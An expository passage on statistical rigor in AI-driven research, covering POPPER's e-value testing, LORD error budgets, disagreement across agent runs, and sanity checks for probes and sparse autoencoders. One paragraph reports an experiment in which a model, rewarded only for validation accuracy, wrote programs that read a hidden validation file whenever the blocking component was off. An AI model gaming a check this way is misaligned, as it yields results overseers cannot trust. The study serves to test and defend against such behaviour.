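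Huang and colleagues built this into a system called POPPER, after the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that scientists should try to refute their hypotheses. It tests hypotheses about tables of data, not text. A language model derives a consequence of the hypothesis and designs a test for it. The model sees only the names and descriptions of the columns, so it can't use the data to choose tests that will succeed. Another model runs the test, and POPPER converts the p-value into an e-value with the formula 1/(2√p). This conversion is conservative. A p-value of 0.05 becomes an e-value of only 2.2, and a single test would need a p-value of 0.000625 to reach 20.

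In one example, POPPER tested whether the gene ZAP70 regulates production of interleukin-2, an immune signal. A test for interactions between proteins gave a p-value of 1, which converts to an e-value of 0.5. A test of whether the relevant genes are active in the same tissues gave a p-value of 0.0088, which raised the product of the e-values to 2.67. A third test failed to run. A test of rare genetic variants then gave a p-value of 0.00047 and brought the product to 30.78, well above the threshold of 10 that POPPER used for a 10% error rate. That final product fits the other figures only if POPPER counted the failed test as an e-value of 0.5.

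Huang and colleagues measured false positives by shuffling the columns of each dataset. They used one benchmark of 86 published findings from six fields and two benchmarks on the genes behind immune signals. The table includes a version of POPPER without the language model that checks each test's relevance, and another that combines p-values by Fisher's method, which assumes the tests are independent.

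| Version | False positives (target 10%) | Power |
|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3%, 8.2%, 8.5% | 64%, 58%, 59% |
| No relevance check | 13.4%, 34.0%, 30.0% | 61%, 90%, 72% |
| Fisher's method | 31.1%, 26.4%, 17.3% | 74%, 80%, 65% |

POPPER's error rates are close to the target or below it. Nine computational biologists did about as well on one of the immune benchmarks but took almost ten times as long. However, the guarantee holds only if every test follows from the main hypothesis. Two genes can be active in the same tissues because both are useful to immune cells, even if neither regulates the other. A test for shared activity would then give a high e-value for the wrong reason, and more tests with the same fault would raise the product of the e-values further. The relevance checker is meant to exclude such tests, but it rated 85% of a sample of proposals as strongly implied by the hypothesis,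 while human raters passed 77%. The measured error rates don't capture this problem well, because shuffling a column removes its confounded links along with any real ones.

### An error budget the agent cannot ignore

E-values let an agent test one hypothesis many times. An agent that tests many hypotheses must also limit the share of false ones among its findings. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure does this, but it requires all the p-values before it can accept any hypothesis. Online procedures decide on each hypothesis as it arrives. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (Sargsyan, 2025) builds one of them, LORD, into the software that runs the agent.

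LORD treats the tolerated error rate α as a budget. It starts with an amount W₀ and adds α − W₀ after each discovery. The threshold for test number t is

γₜW₀ + (α − W₀)(γₜ₋ₐ + γₜ₋ᵦ + …),

where a, b and so on are the numbers of the tests that led to discoveries. The weights γ₁, γ₂, γ₃ and so on shrink and add up to at most 1, so they spread each amount over all later tests. With α at 0.05 and W₀ at 0.005, the first threshold is 0.00027. If the agent discovers nothing, the second is 0.00006 and the thousandth about 0.0000002. In Sargsyan's example, the first hypothesis passes with a p-value of 0.00009, which raises the second threshold to 0.00247. The second hypothesis has a p-value of 0.048 and fails. A discovery earns a more generous threshold because a longer list of findings can contain more false ones without exceeding the same share.

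Sargsyan simulated 2,000 hypotheses, of which 200 were real. A fixed threshold of 0.05 found 64% of the real ones, but 41% of its findings were false. LORD was much stricter than the 5% target for false findings required. Only 1.1% of its findings were false, but it found 29% of the real hypotheses, less than half as many as the fixed threshold.

An agent could still ignore the procedure or look at the validation data. Sargsyan's program prevents the agent from testing a hypothesis without updating the budget. It also gives each hypothesis its own validation data, because an agent that has seen one result may use it to choose its next hypothesis. With 100 hypotheses, each test gets only a hundredth of the data. A separate component runs the agent's code in an environment where the validation file does not exist. Sargsyan tested this component by telling Claude Sonnet 4.6 where the file was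 and rewarding only validation accuracy. Every working program the model wrote read the file when the component was off, and none could when it was on. The main program does not yet use this component.

None of this helps if the p-values are wrong. In one case study, a t-test that treated thirty overlapping portions of the data as independent produced p-values below 0.0001 for three improvements to a classifier, and all three passed LORD. A valid permutation test on separate data produced p-values between 0.125 and 1 for the five proposed improvements, and none passed. The software also would not detect an agent comparing its work with a deliberately weak alternative.

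### Many agents, one dataset

This kind of error control accounts for the tests within a run, but not for repeated runs. If someone ran POPPER ten times on a false hypothesis and reported only the best result, the error rate could rise well above 10%. Several studies from 2026 show how much separate runs on the same data can differ.

*Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that language models produced different analyses even with identical settings, and recommends many runs with models from at least two providers. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), agents tested one fixed hypothesis on each of three datasets, and separate runs often reached opposite verdicts. The runs differed in choices such as which variables to control for and how to calculate standard errors. Changing the model or the role described in the prompt shifted the results, even among analyses that an AI reviewer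 had approved. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), 86% of the reports passed that review, so bad analysis does not explain most of the disagreement. About a third of 1,120 recorded choices fell outside the researchers' list of options, which suggests that fixing every choice in advance would be hard.

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents told to hold opposing views often drew opposite conclusions from the same data, in fields from political science to biology. They had explored different sets of possible analyses. A researcher could therefore get a preferred answer by describing the agent's outlook in the prompt, without rejecting any results.

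*When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) gave 150 agents ten years of trading data for one stock market fund and six hypotheses to test. The agents disagreed about as much as human teams had in an earlier study. After they read the five reports that AI reviewers had rated highest, their results became much more similar, though some differences remained. This agreement is weak evidence that the results are right, since the agents had read the same reports and analysed the same data. If 150 agents analysed only speeches from 2005–07, they could all wrongly conclude that "I ask unanimous consent" is a Republican phrase.

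## Probes that find information in untrained networks

In 2009, Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead Atlantic salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. They reported in *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon* that a spot in the salmon's brain cavity had apparently responded to the photographs.

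A scanner of this kind divides the brain into small blocks called voxels and tracks a signal related to blood oxygen in each. The team showed the salmon 48 photographs in 12 groups, with a rest after each group, and tested every voxel for a difference between photographs and rest. They required a p-value below 0.001 and a cluster of at least three voxels, a standard similar to those in many published studies. A cluster of 81 cubic millimetres in the brain cavity met this standard, as did a smaller one in the spinal column.

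A typical scan has about 130,000 voxels, so about 130 will pass a threshold of 0.001 by chance. Requiring clusters helps less than one might expect, because neighbouring voxels have similar signals, so false positives clump together. No active voxels remained when Bennett and colleagues applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure or controlled the family-wise error rate, even with both limits relaxed from 0.05 to 0.25. All the major software packages offered such corrections, yet about a quarter of the relevant 2008 papers in the journal *NeuroImage* had not used one. The salmon study won an Ig Nobel Prize, and Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* credits it with changing how researchers think about correcting brain scans.

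Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, looked for similar results in language models. A neural network's weights, the settings that training adjusts, start out random. The researchers gave random weights to BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. Although the network had learned nothing, several patterns in its activations correlated with whether a review was positive. A simple classifier trained on the activations also predicted the sentiment of new sentences with better than chance accuracy.

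Correcting for multiple comparisons would not remove this second result, because the random network's activations do contain information about the reviews, whereas the salmon's brain contained none about the photographs. Suppose someone replaces each distinct word with its own random number, so that "terrible" always becomes 4,817. Anyone with enough labelled reviews could learn that 4,817 suggests a negative review, even if the person who made up the code knew nothing about films. A network with random weights is a more complicated code of the same kind.

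### How researchers train a probe

A probe is a classifier trained on a network's activations. To train one for parts of speech, a researcher runs sentences through the network and records each word's activations at one layer. Human annotators have already tagged each word as a noun, a verb and so on. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes a weighted sum of the activations for each possible tag and picks the tag with the highest total. Training adjusts the probe's weights to fit some of the sentences and leaves the network unchanged. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on the remaining sentences.

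A probe can also predict numbers. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) predicted the latitude and longitude of 39,585 places from the activations that their names produced in Llama-2, a family of models from Meta. If A is the table of activations and Y the table of true coordinates, their probe is the table of weights W that minimises

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖².

The first term is the prediction error. The second penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to fit noise, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Gurnee and Tegmark scored each probe by R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that it predicts. An R² of 0 is no better than always guessing the average location, and 1 is perfect. On places held out of training, the probes scored between 0.88 and 0.91. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that such models have the basic ingredients of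 a "world model", an internal picture of the world that goes beyond statistics about words.

A high score on held-out data shows that the activations contain information about the property, but not that the network computed it. The information may have been easy to read from the input, as with the coded reviews, or the probe may have memorised which words are usually nouns. Even if the network did compute the property, it may never use the result, as Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge. Finding out whether it does requires intervening on the activations.

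### Comparing a network with random ones

Méloux and colleagues propose to replace the usual comparison, with random guessing, by a comparison with random networks. The researcher makes B copies of the network with the same architecture but random weights, trains a new probe on each, and calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1).

Suppose a probe on the trained network is 84% accurate, and probes on 3 of 100 random networks are at least as accurate. The p-value is then (1 + 3)/101, or about 0.04. The evidence would seem much stronger if the 84% were compared only with the 50% expected from guessing.

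The formula adds 1 to both numbers because the trained network counts as one of the 101 networks, just as the true matching of rabbis and dates counted as one of the million in the Genesis experiment. With B random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), which is 0.048 for 20 networks and 0.0099 for 100.

This limit matters when a researcher tests many layers. BERT has 12, so a Bonferroni correction at 0.05 requires a p-value of about 0.0042 or less, which is impossible with fewer than 239 random networks. Comparing the trained network's best layer with the best layer of each random network requires fewer random networks, because it is a single test. Only the probes need training, so the test is practical even for fairly large models.

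### Sentiment, parts of speech and places

Méloux and colleagues applied the test to three tasks, with 100 random networks for each. In the first task, probes predicted the sentiment of 1,000 sentences from film reviews, using BERT's activations averaged over each sentence. Probes on every layer of the trained network did far better than random guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. Averaged activations from a random network still reflect which words a sentence contains, and those words reveal a lot about its sentiment.

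The trained network's advantage grew in the later layers, so training may have had a real effect that this experiment could not establish. Brain researchers are also tempted to treat weak evidence of an effect as evidence of no effect. In *Go Figure*, Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) argue that hiding regions below the significance threshold does this, and that brain images should show them too.

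For the second task, the probes identified the part of speech of each word in 500 sentences. Accuracy was highest in BERT's middle layers, as earlier studies had found, and only those layers did significantly better than the random networks. Their advantage over the random networks was also much smaller than their advantage over always guessing the most common tag. Méloux and colleagues caution that the other layers still contain information about parts of speech. Much of it is available from the word alone, since a word like "hospital" is nearly always a noun, and it remains after passing through random layers.

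The third task was to predict Gurnee and Tegmark's place coordinates from Pythia-160m, a model with 160 million parameters. For this task, the random networks kept only one trained part, the token embeddings, which are the fixed lists of numbers that a model looks up for each word or piece of a word before its first layer. A probe on the embeddings alone had an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after all the random layers. Probes on the trained layers did slightly better than probes on the random ones, and by the final layers the difference was about 25 times the standard deviation of the random networks' scores.

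Even so, the effect is small, because the random networks' scores barely varied. Part of the advantage may also come from the random layers damaging the embeddings. A network that passed its embeddings along unchanged would score 0.45 at the last layer and beat 0.38, though it would have computed nothing about geography. To show that the later layers improve on the embeddings, a researcher also has to compare their scores with 0.45.

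### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) were mainly concerned that the probe might learn the task by itself. For their control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same 45 used for parts of speech. If "dog" drew tag 17, it had tag 17 in every sentence. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can do well on the control task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

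The table compares a linear probe with more flexible ones on ELMo, a language model from 2018. The flexible probes pass the activations through a hidden layer of their own. The last row shows results for a network with random weights that receives ELMo's trained word embeddings.

| Activations from | Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, first layer | linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
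| ELMo, first layer | 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| ELMo, first layer | 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| ELMo, second layer | linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Untrained network | linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units is only 0.1 points more accurate on parts of speech than the linear one, but it memorises so well that its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Cutting it to 10 hidden units barely reduces its accuracy and makes it much more selective. Dropout, a popular way to constrain probes by randomly switching off some of their inputs during training, did not reliably help.

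A probe on ELMo's second layer is only 0.3 points more accurate than one on the untrained network, which on its own would suggest that the layer has learned almost nothing about parts of speech. But the control task shows that words are harder to recognise from the second layer, and Hewitt and Liang concluded that a probe there must rely more on information the network has derived from context. Their explanation is plausible, but selectivity does not measure how much a layer has learned about grammar, since it can rise merely because the layer retains less information about individual words.

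Control tasks also assume that only the probe can learn the random tags. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption. Its method uses a trained prompt to get the answer from the language model, without a separate classifier. The method scored 74.48% on the control task, less than 20 points below its accuracy on parts of speech, which made it the least selective method in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure. Other tests in the study suggested the opposite. A pretrained model may be good at linking words to arbitrary tags, in which case a high control score partly reflects that ability.

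### Maps of the world

Other critics compared the supposed world models with much simpler systems. In *Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims*, Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024) took places from ten countries with leading football teams and fed the places' coordinates, with some noise and many irrelevant numbers added, into a small network with random weights. A linear probe on the network's activations produced a rough map of the world. This shows that a probe can recover information supplied in the input, but it is not a close parallel to Llama-2, which received only names. The added noise was also just a few degrees, which is small on a world map.

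Altmeyer and colleagues trained probes to predict inflation from statements by the US Federal Reserve, using a language model that other researchers had adapted to classify such statements. The probes did about as well as a simple forecast based on past inflation. The researchers then tested the probes on made-up sentences about birds, including one on the need to bring the number of doves back to target and avoid "dovelation". The probes predicted higher inflation when the birds were multiplying and lower inflation when they were declining, though the difference was smaller than for sentences about prices.

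The probes had evidently picked up on something like talk of rising and falling. The model could still have a separate representation of prices. Training a probe only on statements by central bankers doesn't teach it to ignore birds, so the test is more informative about the probe than about the model. It does show that a researcher can't tell what a probe has found from its training labels alone.

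The closest comparison tests static word embeddings on the same place names. This older technique gives each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that often occur near it. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) averaged these lists over the words in each name and got an R² of 0.50 to 0.59, compared with the 0.88 to 0.91 Gurnee and Tegmark got with Llama-2. Barenholtz found that language models did better mostly at putting places in the right country, and that every method ordered places poorly within countries. Embeddings trained on links between Wikipedia articles, which distinguish places that share a name, matched Pythia-2.8B, a larger relative of Pythia-160m.

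Gurnee and Tegmark had foreseen part of this problem. If a model represented only which country a place is in, a probe could learn each country's location from the labels and put every place at its country's centre. To check for this, they trained probes with all the places in one country left out at a time. They measured error as the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to the target's true location than the target's own predicted position was. For the largest Llama-2 model, leaving out the target's country raised this error from about 7% to 16%. Random predictions would give 50%. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction but the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the model itself represents space, and noted that a hierarchy of regions could produce the same result.

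### What each null model tests

Random networks, control tasks and word embeddings are all null models, but they remove different things.

| Null model | What it keeps | What a better score than the null's suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | the trained network and the texts | The activations are related to the labels. |
| Random weights throughout | the architecture and the texts | Training made the property easier to read. |
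| Random layers with trained embeddings | the embeddings and the texts | Training the later layers made the property easier to read or kept it from being lost. |
| Control task | the trained network and the identity of each word | The probe did more than memorise a tag for each word. |
| Simple features of the text | the texts | The activations offer more than those features do. |

Shuffled labels are the weakest of these, because even a random network can pass. If each sentence gets a random label, what a probe learns from some sentences doesn't help with the others, so its accuracy on held-out data falls to chance. In a control task, each word keeps the same tag wherever it appears, so a probe can improve its accuracy by memorising the tags. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, describes control tasks as giving random labels to inputs but does not mention that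 each word keeps its label.

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) trained probes to predict from a 70-billion-parameter model's activations whether a prompt would lead to an unusual kind of response. The best layer reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) of 0.87. Shuffled labels served as a weak null, and from layer 16 onward the probes scored higher with the real labels than with any of 200 shuffled sets. A stronger null was a probe on a small model that never gave such responses. It reached 0.72, because the prompts that caused the responses were more ambiguous and any competent model's activations reflect that ambiguity. Only the remaining margin of about 14 points could reflect something specific to the large model, and part of it may come from the large model representing the prompts in more detail.

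A null model can also test for one suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning to predict whether copying a state into another run would succeed. Early states succeeded more often than late ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting how far along the reasoning was. Shuffling the labels only among states at the same position preserves that shortcut and removes any other link between states and labels. All 50 probes in the main analysis still did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

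Some null models are useless for a particular method. Méloux and colleagues list random rotations of the activations among the possible nulls. A rotation mixes the activations but preserves all the distances between them, so it is a sensible null for a claim about individual activations. But a probe like Gurnee and Tegmark's can undo any rotation by rotating its weights, which leaves the penalty λ‖W‖² unchanged. Every rotated copy would then score the same as the original, and with B copies the p-value would be (1 + B)/(B + 1) = 1, however good the probe.

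A researcher who tries several nulls and reports the most favourable one has the same freedom as someone who tries several spellings of a rabbi's name. Méloux and colleagues therefore ask authors to report which null they used. Deciding in advance how large a difference would matter also helps. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) counts a probe as successful only if it significantly beats probes trained on shuffled labels and its average score is at least 5% higher than theirs.

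### Information that was already in the text

If a probe can read a place's location from Llama-2, the information is there, even if a simpler system could supply it too. By the data-processing inequality, no layer can contain more information about a place than the input and the network's fixed weights together provide. But if containing information were the only test, a network could never do better than the text it is given.

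A network can make information easier to use, just as decrypting a letter makes it readable without adding to its contents. Claims about what a network has computed are therefore claims about how much easier it has made information to use, relative to some starting point. The third experiment uses the trained embeddings as the starting point, so it shows how little the later layers add. It cannot show how much the whole model has learned about places, because the embeddings are part of the model, and training may have put much of the geographic information behind Pythia's 0.45 in them. Randomizing the embeddings too would give a better estimate of that total.

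Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes to report a probe's score together with a floor, the score that simple features of the input achieve. If the best possible score is 1, the share of the available improvement that the probe captures is

(probe score − floor) / (1 − floor).

For places, the floor came from counts of two- to four-letter sequences in the name. Endings like "-ville" and "-stan" reveal a lot about where a place is, and these counts alone gave an R² of 0.61. The probe on the largest Llama-2 model scored 0.91, an improvement of 0.30 out of a possible 0.39, or 77%. The table includes other published probes that Garg checked in the same way. Scores for places are R², and the rest are accuracies.

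| What the probe predicts | Floor | Published probes |
|---|---|---|
| Location of places worldwide | 0.61 | 0.88–0.91 |
| Location of places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.22–0.36 |
| Whether a translation is correct, after training on number comparisons | 0.49 | 0.97 |
| A user's age, gender, education and social status | 0.92–0.98 | 0.94–0.98 |

The New York probes do no better than a baseline that uses only the spelling of the names, which often include a borough or a number. The truth probe does far better than its baseline, because the wording that helps identify false statements about numbers doesn't help with Spanish vocabulary. Both baselines depend on the features chosen, and a better set of simple features might score higher.

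The last row shows when the objection holds. A company that wants to know what its chatbot could infer about a user's age can rely on an accurate probe, whether the model computed the age or the user's words revealed it. But the probe's accuracy is not evidence that the model has formed a picture of the user, because the conversations in that study were role-played and written to reveal these attributes, so a program that only counts words and phrases does about as well.

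## Readable features found in randomized networks

A probe can find only properties that someone has labelled. To look for others, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, which needs no labels, on a network's activations. They then have a language model describe the autoencoder's latents. HypotheSAEs used a similar method on embeddings of speeches. Because nobody has a list of the correct latents for a real network, researchers judge an autoencoder indirectly, for example by how well the descriptions predict when each latent is active. Two studies applied such scores to networks or autoencoders with random parts, which often scored almost as well as the trained ones.

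### From activations to latents

These autoencoders work on a language model's activations at one layer, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The encoder turns the list of activations h into a much longer list z, with one number for each latent:

z = σ(Eh + b).

E holds a set of weights for each latent, so each number in z starts as a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. The function σ then sets most of these numbers to zero. In the design called TopK, it keeps the k largest. The decoder tries to rebuild the activations from the few latents that remain active:

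ĥ = Dz + c.

Each column of D is a direction in the space of possible activations. The decoder adds up the directions of the active latents, each multiplied by its value in z. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce the error ‖h − ĥ‖², and some designs add a penalty for active latents. Explained variance, the usual measure of success, is the R² of the reconstruction.

Different sets of directions can reconstruct the same activations equally well. Similarly, any walk through a city can be described by how far it goes north and east, or by how far it goes along any other two perpendicular directions. But if the streets run diagonally and most walks follow a single street, describing a walk by the street directions usually takes one number instead of two. Researchers limit the number of active latents in the autoencoder, hoping it will find the network's equivalent of the street directions.

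### Descriptions written and scored by a language model

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested 200 latents from each autoencoder. For each latent, they gave GPT-4o-mini up to 15 passages that activated it strongly and asked for a short description. A second copy of the model then used the description to predict which of 100 passages activated the latent. Half of the passages did, so random guessing would score 0.5.

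In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues mainly used a variant that marks individual tokens and asks the language model which marks are correct. Their score is the probability that the model rates a correct example above an incorrect one, so guessing again gives 0.5.

A high score means that the description predicts when the latent is active, but it is weak evidence about what the latent does in the network. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 autoencoders on three models and tried to steer the models' output by adding latents' directions to the activations. The rank correlation between description scores and steering success was 0.30, which means that if two of the autoencoders are picked at random, the one with higher description scores will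 also steer better about 65% of the time.

### The same scores from random weights

Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. For each model they compared five versions.

| Version | Token embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | trained | trained |
| Randomized, embeddings kept | trained | random, with the trained weights' mean and variance |
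| Randomized throughout | random, with the trained mean and variance | random, with the trained weights' mean and variance |
| Untrained | as they were before training | as they were before training |
| Noise control | new random numbers every time a token occurs | trained |

In the largest model, the curves summarizing the description scores overlapped for the trained and randomized versions, while the noise control stayed near chance. Reconstruction scores were often similar too. Training the autoencoders on more data did not change this pattern. In the one-billion-parameter model, some very small autoencoders reconstructed the activations far worse than the standard ones but still had similar description scores.

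The noise control shows that the scoring does not pass every latent. It also suggests that consistent input matters. In the random networks, unlike in the control, a word always starts with the same numbers, as in the coded film reviews. Random layers can also preserve a sparse structure in their input. Suppose the input is x = Fs, a combination of a few directions, where most of the numbers in s are zero. A random layer that multiplies x by W gives Wx = (WF)s. This changes the directions, but the same few numbers in s are still nonzero, so an autoencoder can find them again. Real layers are not purely linear, and Heap and colleagues found signs that random layers may even make their input sparser. They did not settle which effect matters more.

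### One token or many

One latent from a randomized network was active on the token "lat" in "latimes", "Dovlatov" and "superlativeness". Another was active on "Christian" in both "Christian leaders" and "Hans Christian Anderson" [sic]. Such latents are easy to describe, but they are not evidence that the network learned what the words mean.

Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity spreads over different tokens by calculating its entropy, the sum of −p ln p over all tokens, where p is the share of the activity that falls on a token. A latent active only on "lat" has an entropy of 0, and one whose activity spreads evenly over 20 tokens has an entropy of about 3. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, but in the randomized models it tended to be lower and did not rise in the same way.

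Entropy is useful evidence when combined with the description score, but it does not indicate quality on its own, since the noise control had consistently high entropy. In the randomized versions of the largest model, latents with higher entropy tended to have worse descriptions. Only the trained version had latents that were active on many different tokens and still fitted their descriptions. This suggests that training produced more abstract features, although entropy is a crude measure of abstraction. For example, a latent active on "small", "Small" and "SMALL" has an entropy above 1 but is not very abstract.

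Two earlier studies found clearer differences between trained and random models. Bricken and colleagues reported in 2023 that description scores separated trained one-layer models from random ones. In Heap and colleagues' smallest models, the randomized versions also scored relatively low, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. Karvonen and colleagues found in 2024 that autoencoders extracted far more meaningful structure from models trained on chess games than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that meaningful features are easier to find with text because a rare word is often a meaningful concept, while a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare. The chess study also tested latents against facts about the board. A single move does not reveal the whole position, so a latent that follows one token would do badly on such a test.

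### Planted features

Researchers can also test autoencoders on synthetic activations built from known directions. Korznikov and colleagues combined 3,200 directions into such activations, trained four autoencoder designs on them and counted how many directions each recovered. In the realistic setting, three designs recovered only 7–9% of the directions, although they explained 71% of the variance. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%, so the abstract's statement that autoencoders recover "only 9%" leaves out the best design.

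TopK also did best on a benchmark with a more complicated set of planted features. The average cosine between each true direction and its closest latent (1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular) was 0.64 or 0.83 for TopK, depending on k, and between 0.31 and 0.50 for the others. Korznikov and colleagues still attribute TopK's success to the simplicity of synthetic data, because on a real model TopK had no clear advantage over versions with random parts. But they measured that advantage with the same scores that they consider too weak to detect real features.

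Researchers can also use planted features to test benchmark scores. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 autoencoders on synthetic activations and compared their benchmark scores with how well they had recovered the true features. Probing scores, which measure how well a few latents identify a known property, tracked true recovery fairly well when the probe used one latent, with a rank correlation of 0.70. But with 16 latents, nearly every autoencoder scored above 0.99, even though the match between their latents and the planted directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. On another popular benchmark, which tests the removal of a misleading cue from a classifier, an autoencoder built from the true features scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones.

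An autoencoder that recovers few features exactly may still have learned something about them. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) used a trained decoder as the starting point for a slower method of finding planted features. It reports an initial match with the true features of 0.87 for a TopK decoder and 0.30 for random directions. The random start took about 50 rounds to reach a level that the trained one reached in five. The advantage was smaller for two other designs.

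### Autoencoders with frozen parts

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues built null models by restricting the autoencoder's training. They used a trained language model, whereas Heap and colleagues had randomized theirs. One version freezes the decoder's directions at random values and trains the encoder. Another freezes the encoder at random values and trains the decoder. A third, the soft-frozen decoder, lets each decoder direction move as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting direction stays at or above 0.8.

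In the study's main comparison, the frozen versions scored 0.87 for descriptions, 0.69 for probing and 0.73 for editing, while trained autoencoders scored 0.90, 0.72 and 0.72. In the editing test, researchers replace some latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit changes the model's answer for the country Paris is in to Japan, but leaves its answer for the language spoken there as French. The table gives the results for one design at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model.

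| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No single frozen version matches the trained autoencoder throughout. The 0.69 for probing comes from the frozen decoder, whose random directions were drawn to resemble real activations, and the 0.73 for editing comes from the soft-frozen one. Across two models and three layers, the trained autoencoders were significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. Some of those comparisons involved weaker variants of the frozen versions. But each autoencoder had only three runs, so the comparisons that showed no significant difference are weak evidence that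 the versions are equally good.

It also matters which part is frozen. Descriptions and probing depend on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines, and freezing the decoder leaves the encoder free to learn. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder instead, only about 30% of the latents had description scores above 0.7, while the average for the trained autoencoder was 0.90. Learning evidently makes latents easier to describe.

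Probing scores fall less when the encoder is frozen, partly because the test uses the best of 73,728 latents for each property. With so many random directions, one is likely to separate, say, positive reviews from negative ones fairly well. As with the probes on random networks, correcting for multiple comparisons would not remove this result.

On the editing test, every version scored between 0.48 and 0.53 at the other two layers, including the fully trained one. The score averages success at changing the target fact and success at leaving other facts alone, so an edit that changed nothing would get 0 and 1, or 0.5 on average. A tie near 0.5 therefore doesn't show that random parts work as well as trained ones. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, treats layer 12 as the informative comparison for this reason. It also cites a test on a known circuit that identifies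 who receives something in a sentence, where a frozen decoder gave much less control than trained ones.

### How random is the soft-frozen decoder?

The soft-frozen decoder comes closest to the trained autoencoder on editing, but it is also the version whose directions can change during training. Each direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, which lets it turn by up to about 37 degrees. If r is the starting direction and u is any direction perpendicular to it, training can reach 0.8r + 0.6u, which has a cosine of 0.6 with u. In Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with any given direction, and even the best of 73,728 random directions would reach only about 0.09.

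Korznikov and colleagues calculated that a soft-frozen decoder has less than a 1 in 10^315 chance of being able to match an arbitrary feature exactly. This does not rule out a cosine similarity of 0.6 with every feature that matters, which may be enough to edit a fact.

They also tried stricter limits. The table also includes the fully trained and fully frozen versions, and its second column gives the largest possible cosine with a direction perpendicular to the starting one.

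| Minimum cosine with the start | Largest cosine with a new direction | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no limit | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Korznikov and colleagues emphasise that probing and editing scores barely fall as the limit tightens from 0.80 to 0.95. But the editing score drops to 0.56 when the directions cannot move at all, so a small amount of movement seems to matter a lot for editing. The probing score changes little, as expected, because it depends on the encoder.

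They chose 0.8 because they had noticed that an ordinary autoencoder reaches most of its final explained variance within the first 5% of training, while its directions are still close to their random starts. This raises a further problem, because if ordinary directions never moved much further, the soft-frozen version would be almost an ordinary autoencoder, and it would be no surprise that the two score alike.

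### Weak scores or unreal features

The study's conclusions differ between versions. A summary posted with the first version called autoencoders "barely better than random baselines". The abstract accepted at the machine-learning conference ICML concludes only that current evaluation metrics are not enough to certify that features are meaningful. The abstract of the November 2026 revision still states that autoencoders do not reliably decompose a model's mechanisms, but the revision's closing discussion describes the work as a critique of evaluation and "not a verdict against SAEs".

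An autoencoder with random directions can get a description score of almost 0.9, so a score of 0.9 is not good evidence that an autoencoder's directions are real features of the network. The experiments support this conclusion about evaluation, but they do not show that the features are unreal, because real features could also score this high.

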